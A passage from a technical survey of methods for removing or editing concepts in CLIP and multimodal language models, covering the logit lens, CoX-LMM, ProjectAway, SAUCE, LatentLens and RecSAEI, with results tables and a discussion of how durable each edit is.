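| Retrieval | Target images are still easy to find | Example pictures, no scores |
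| Brief retraining | The knowledge returns unusually fast | No |
| Never-trained model | The edited model differs from one that never saw the target | No |
| Sibling classes | The edit damaged similar things | Yes, as an average |
| Co-occurring objects | The edit damaged the target's surroundings | One illustration |
| Transfer datasets | The edit damaged general knowledge | Yes |
| Fresh decomposition | Other concepts changed unexpectedly | No |

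The retrieval pictures show fewer marmosets after unlearning, but other monkeys and pandas still appear. In a second example, aeroplanes largely disappear while ships remain. If the queries were class names, as the captions suggest, these pictures test the same link between images and text as zero-shot accuracy.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ICED does not formally guarantee removing every trace of the target, and they suggest combining it with stronger verification. On the published evidence, a company could accept the edited model if it only wants to stop "airplane" from being the top label on pictures like those in CIFAR-10. It should not treat the model as satisfying a request to delete the concept, because the RN101 version must still recognise many aeroplanes in STL10.

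## Editing generative models through their own word vocabulary

CLIP outputs a vector, but many models that use CLIP write text. In LLaVA, an open multimodal language model, CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into 576 vectors, one for each patch of a 24 × 24 grid. A small network, the connector, maps these vectors into the space of the language model's word vectors, and the language model processes them together with the user's question. Such a model already uses a dictionary of named atoms to choose its next word.

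### Reading a vector with the output layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and predicts one token at a time. Its last step multiplies the final internal vector by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token. This gives every token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to the internal vector h_l at an earlier layer l:

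scores = W_U h_l.

The highest-scoring tokens serve as labels for h_l. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the vectors for patches of a plate had uninformative labels in the early layers, but had the labels "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward.

Like zero-shot classification, the logit lens scores each token separately, so it doesn't divide the vector among the words as SpLiCE does.

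### CoX-LMM: learn the directions, then read their names

Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, combined the logit lens with a decomposition. Their method, CoX-LMM, analyses one word at a time:

1. Choose a word, such as "dog", and collect images for which both the model's caption and a human caption contain it. For "dog" there were 3,693 training images.
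2. For each image, take the internal vector from which the model first predicts "dog". These vectors, of 4,096 numbers each, form the columns of a matrix Z.
3. Find 20 directions U and weights V that minimise ‖Z − UV‖² + λ‖V‖₁, with V ≥ 0 and no direction longer than one.
4. Multiply each direction by W_U and keep the highest-scoring tokens that are English words of at least three letters, leaving out very common words such as "the". Show them with the five images that have the largest weights.

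The objective is semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF), the same one used for word vectors in 2012. The weights cannot be negative, but the directions can contain negative numbers. Ordinary nonnegative factorisation wouldn't work because the model's internal vectors contain negative numbers.

The main experiments used DePALM, a captioning model that joins a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen language model. The directions for "dog" represented concepts such as black dogs, brown dogs, long hair, puppies, running, and dogs with cats. One direction represented hot dogs, so the method separated two meanings of the same token.

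Parekh and colleagues compared semi-NMF with k-means and with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions and allows negative weights. The first figure in each cell below measures how well a test image matches the words of its strongest direction, as scored by a separate CLIP model. The figure in brackets is the average share of a direction's words that also appear in another direction's list, so lower is better.

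| Word | Random words | PCA | K-means | Semi-NMF | Human captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.519 | 0.559 (0.004) | 0.599 (0.501) | 0.610 (0.086) | 0.783 |
| Bus | 0.507 | 0.509 (0.002) | 0.645 (0.487) | 0.634 (0.177) | 0.736 |
| Train | 0.496 | 0.554 (0.015) | 0.657 (0.367) | 0.646 (0.107) | 0.727 |
| Cat | 0.539 | 0.541 (0.000) | 0.608 (0.500) | 0.627 (0.146) | 0.798 |

Semi-NMF and k-means match the images about equally well, since the differences are much smaller than the variation between images. Semi-NMF's advantage is that its directions have different names. The k-means centres for "dog" decode to many of the same words, probably because each centre contains much of what all the dog vectors share. PCA avoids this repetition, but its words fit the images less well.

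The match scores are also less impressive than they look, because random words already score about 0.5. For "dog" and "cat", semi-NMF scores only about a third of the way from random words to human captions.

In the early layers, the decoded words matched the images no better than random words did. The match began to improve noticeably between layers 20 and 25 of 32. This doesn't show that the early vectors lack visual content. CoX-LMM reads the position just before "dog", where the input is a word such as "a", and the model may need many layers to bring in information from the image. Later work found that the unembedding matrix is also a poor tool for reading early layers.

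A small check on about 160 test images measured how specific four of the directions were. All the images that strongly activated the "hot dog" direction showed hot dogs. The matching share was 93.3% for black dogs, 76% for brown or orange dogs and 50% for bulldogs. The "bulldog" direction also responded to toy dogs, so deleting it would probably affect toys as well.

CoX-LMM describes a model without editing it, but there is evidence that directions of this kind can control a model's output. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-NMF to neuron activations in three text-only language models. They amplified one direction at a time while the model continued the phrase "I think that", and another model scored the results for the intended concept and for fluency. The semi-NMF directions steered the text better than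 sparse autoencoder features did, and better than a supervised method that subtracts the average vector of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it. Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025), from the group behind CoX-LMM, use visual and textual concepts to steer multimodal models without training in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*.

### ProjectAway: subtract an object's name from the image

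Multimodal language models sometimes mention objects that aren't in the picture, an error known as hallucination. *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the logit lens to find these objects and an algorithm called ProjectAway to remove them.

For each object, they take the highest probability that the logit lens gives to its name at any image position and any layer. This "internal confidence" is usually higher for objects that are really there. They then edit the image vectors at one layer inside the language model. The direction to remove is not a row of W_U. It is the internal vector t that the language model produces at a chosen layer for the last token of the object's name. For each image vector k, ProjectAway computes p = k·t. If p is positive, it replaces k with

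k′ = k − α(p/‖t‖²)t,

and otherwise it leaves k alone. This condition avoids the reversal that Seo and Kim found, in which suppressing a direction also shrank vectors that pointed away from the target.

The dot product of the new vector with t is (1 − α)p, so α = 1 makes the two perpendicular. Jiang and colleagues set α to 1.5 for InstructBLIP and 3.5 for LLaVA, which gives dot products of −0.5p and −2.5p. In LLaVA, the edited vector therefore points away from the object more strongly than the original pointed towards it.

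Subtracting a projection also removes the part of a concept that its synonyms carry, which deleting a concept weight leaves in place. In the earlier example with "grass" and "lawn", deleting the weight on "grass" left about half the grass content. Projecting away "grass" with α = 1 would remove all of it and reduce the dot product with "lawn" to 0.03. But it would also remove whatever unrelated concepts share with the "grass" direction.

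The table shows how often the edited model stopped mentioning an object in its captions for 5,000 COCO images.

| Model | Hallucinated, one at a time | Hallucinated, all together | Real, one at a time | Real, all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 83.3% | 74.3% | 16.2% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA | 86.0% | 72.8% | 6.9% | 8.3% |

These tests used human annotations to identify the hallucinations. When Jiang and colleagues used the models' internal confidence instead, editing reduced the number of hallucinated objects in 500 captions from 564 to 419 for InstructBLIP and from 583 to 444 for LLaVA.

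For unlearning, the results on real objects matter more. The paper describes the removal rates as high for both kinds of object, but LLaVA still mentioned real objects about 93% of the time. This is partly because Jiang and colleagues chose settings that did not reduce the number of real objects in the captions. At much higher values of α, the real objects did disappear, but the captions became nonsensical. ProjectAway is therefore useful for correcting a model that reports objects missing from the image, but there is little evidence that it can make a model forget an object that is clearly visible.

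### SAUCE: reverse the features in the vision encoder

*SAUCE* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove things that are in the picture. It edits the vision encoder, before the image reaches the language model, using a sparse autoencoder trained on the encoder's second-to-last layer. The autoencoder has 64 features for each dimension of that layer, or 65,536 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 81,920 for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Training it on ImageNet with one H100 graphics card took about 54 hours for LLaVA and 72 for Llama.

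The features have no names, so SAUCE selects them with example images. For each concept, Li and colleagues collected 200 images that show it and compared them with images that don't. If μᵢ is the average activation of feature i, its score is

Sᵢ = μᵢ(with)/Σⱼ μⱼ(with) − μᵢ(without)/Σⱼ μⱼ(without).

Dividing by the sums turns each average into a share of the total activation, so a set of images that activates all features strongly gets no advantage. Whenever the model runs, SAUCE multiplies the highest-scoring features by −0.5 and passes the autoencoder's reconstruction to the next layer. The negative factor pushes the vector in the opposite direction, whereas a factor of zero would only delete the features.

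The tests covered 30 concrete concepts (objects and sports) and 30 abstract ones (colours, emotions and materials). Each cell below shows SAUCE's score in per cent, followed in brackets by the highest score among four fine-tuning methods on that test.

| Test | LLaVA, concrete | LLaVA, abstract | Llama, concrete | Llama, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent from descriptions | 86.3 (74.6) | 83.1 (61.3) | 93.8 (78.0) | 86.3 (63.8) |
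| Concept denied in yes-or-no answers | 91.5 (79.7) | 87.4 (64.6) | 94.1 (80.1) | 90.5 (66.6) |
| Similar concepts retained | 90.6 (84.7) | 82.7 (80.3) | 92.7 (85.4) | 84.2 (82.2) |
| Other concepts retained | 93.7 (90.5) | 83.4 (85.9) | 93.5 (88.3) | 86.5 (88.3) |
| General ability (MME benchmark) | 90.1 (90.2) | 85.2 (85.6) | 91.0 (92.8) | 90.7 (93.1) |

SAUCE removes concepts clearly more thoroughly than fine-tuning does, especially abstract ones, with similar damage elsewhere. But a false description counts as a success in the forgetting scores. After "bird" was removed, the model described a red-headed bird as a red and black cat, and after "green" was removed, it called the tree yellow. The earlier example, where "plate" replaced a frisbee, shows the same problem on a smaller scale. This may be acceptable if the aim is to keep a concept out of the text, but the user gets a wrong description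 of the picture.

The table also has no forgetting score for the unedited model, which may often leave an emotion or a material out of its descriptions anyway. *SAE++* (2026) suppresses autoencoder features in the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B and avoids this problem by testing only pictures whose original caption mentions the concept.

SAUCE also replaces the layer's vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which discards the residual even for images that don't contain the concept. Running the autoencoder without changing any features would show how much of the damage comes from reconstruction alone.

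An autoencoder must be trained for each vision encoder, but not for each concept. The one trained for LLaVA-1.5-7B also worked in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has the same encoder, and the concept was absent from 84.3% of descriptions. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, whose encoder takes higher-resolution images, the concept was absent from 59.0% of descriptions, and general ability fell to 40.7%.

### What a token vocabulary cannot name

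SAUCE needs example images because its features have no words attached. Reading names from the output vocabulary removes the need for these images, but the tokens are often poor names for the features.

Many tokens are only fragments of words. For example, one model splits "belfry" into "b", "elf" and "ry" (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026, *LatentLens*). Some fragments label vectors that contain nothing specific to the picture. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found that about 40% of the image vectors entering the language model hardly depend on the image. The input tokens closest to two groups of these vectors were "igh" and "jav". Removing both groups from LLaVA-1.5-7B left its average benchmark score practically unchanged, at 52.8 compared with 52.7. A strange label like these therefore does not necessarily indicate a hidden concept.

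The other 60% have the opposite problem. Fan and colleagues found that one such vector often combines an object's identity with its colour, its shape and any text printed on it, so the single best token can name only one of these.

A token can also have several senses, but the row of W_U for "dog" is the same whether the picture shows an animal or a sausage. *Capsule Lens* (2026) separates senses by clustering the vectors that a word produces in different sentences. It then uses the difference between two cluster centres to steer a small language model from one meaning to another, although the evidence is selected examples.

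ProjectAway scores a name of more than one token by its most probable token, so a fragment common to many words can make an absent object look present. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead has the language model propose whole phrases based on the highest-scoring tokens, then derives a vector for each phrase and compares it with the original vector. On 2,400 fill-in-the-blank questions for text-only models, the better of two versions scored 54.5% for ranking the right concept in the top ten, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method. Replacing one concept's vector with another's also shifted the models' answers, so the derived vectors might be usable for editing.

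The choice of layer can matter more than any of this. The unembedding matrix fits the last layer and is used to predict the next token, which doesn't always describe the current input. On an image patch containing the printed word "couch", the logit lens gave "potato", presumably because of the phrase "couch potato". Someone who relied on that label would remove the wrong concept.

LatentLens replaces the token vocabulary with words in context. Krojer and colleagues ran almost three million image captions through the language model and stored each word's internal vectors at eight layers. They then labelled each image vector with the closest stored words and the captions they came from, such as "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the top five labels fitted the image, and its judgements agreed substantially with those of humans. At least one label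 fitted for 68% of image vectors with LatentLens, 32% with the input word vectors and 24% with the logit lens, averaged over 15 models and all the layers tested.

In each of nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained, the logit lens found fitting labels for less than 25% of the vectors at the lower layers. LatentLens found fitting labels for most of the same vectors. The image vectors were often closest to words from the middle layers, even at the language model's input. This suggests that the logit lens's poor results in early layers are largely due to the method itself. But LatentLens found fitting labels for only 33% to 35% of vectors in two larger models, and Krojer and colleagues have not tested whether the labels have any bearing on what the model writes.

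A concept's strength can depend on the question too. In many models the image comes before the text, and each vector can draw only on what precedes it, so the question cannot affect the image vectors. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) puts the text first in two recent models. Prompts to focus on shape or colour strengthened the corresponding directions in the image vectors. With text first, a fixed threshold such as ProjectAway's might therefore classify the same object as real under one prompt and hallucinated under another.

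### Reading a feature by reconstructing the image

Some visual details have no convenient name. A sparse autoencoder feature may respond to pictures of birds with pale tails, but those pictures don't show whether the feature encodes the colour, the shape or the position of the tail. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) proposed changing the feature and looking at the result.

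Their method, RecSAEI, takes a patch vector h in which the feature has activation z and direction w. It multiplies the activation by γ and adds only the resulting change to the original vector:

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw.

Unlike SAUCE, RecSAEI keeps the residual. It edits the patches that account for at least 80% of a feature's activation, then uses a separate decoder to turn the edited vectors back into an image. For one feature, increasing γ made a bird's tail brighter and whiter while the rest of the picture stayed much the same, which suggested that the feature represents colour.

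To compare explanations, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Terra two similar test images and asked which one activated a feature more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows accuracy for features of DINOv3, a vision model.

| Evidence about the feature | Bird photographs (NABirds) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Images with high activation | 66.3% | 74.7% |
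| Images with high and low activation | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| The same images and reconstructions | 74.8% | 76.2% |

GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the text descriptions from the images with high activation, so the first two rows show how much was lost by replacing those images with text. The loss was 3.5 points for birds and under one point for ImageNet, where common words describe the classes better. Adding reconstructions to both sets of images helped in seven of eight combinations of dataset and vision model, but by less than two points each time. Images with low activation helped considerably more with the birds, and they require no decoder.

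The reconstructions are also an imperfect guide to the feature. When Gu and colleagues fed the edited images back into the encoder, the feature had changed in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. The figure was 87.0% for features of the vector that summarises the whole image, which they changed through combinations of patch features. A person can look at a reconstruction and decide to suppress the feature, but someone who wants to remove "glasses" still needs words or example images to find the right feature.

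### Which edits last

ProjectAway, SAUCE and SAE++ alter a model's internal vectors while it is running and leave its parameters unchanged, so the operator has to apply the edit on every run. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) also works this way, adding directions from a text-only language model to the internal vectors of a multimodal model built on it. CoX-LMM, LatentLens and RecSAEI are tools for inspecting a model and don't change it. Of the edits compared here, only those in the fine-tuned models compared with SAUCE persist without being reapplied.

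The operator can switch a temporary edit off, change its strength or combine several concepts without retraining. Li and colleagues also found the edit fairly robust. When they translated the questions into Chinese or compressed the model to four bits per parameter, SAUCE's score on yes-or-no questions fell by about 5%, compared with more than 10% for the two strongest fine-tuning methods. But both tests left the edit switched on, and anyone who has the model's files can run the model without SAUCE and get the original answers.

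Some temporary edits could become permanent. Suppose ProjectAway subtracted the projection from every image vector at the language model's input, whatever the sign of the dot product. The connector's last step computes k = Wa + b, so a developer could replace W and b with

W′ = (I − αttᵀ/‖t‖²)W and b′ = (I − αttᵀ/‖t‖²)b

and get the same result with no extra step. The actual algorithm resists this because it edits only vectors with a positive dot product, and for LLaVA it does so at layer 19, well past the connector. SAUCE's autoencoder is nonlinear for a similar reason. A developer could instead retrain the vision encoder to reproduce the edited vectors, much as ICED does for CLIP, but the result would then need the same tests for remaining knowledge as any other unlearned model.

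Until someone does this, these edits suit a company that runs the model on its own servers and can enforce them there.
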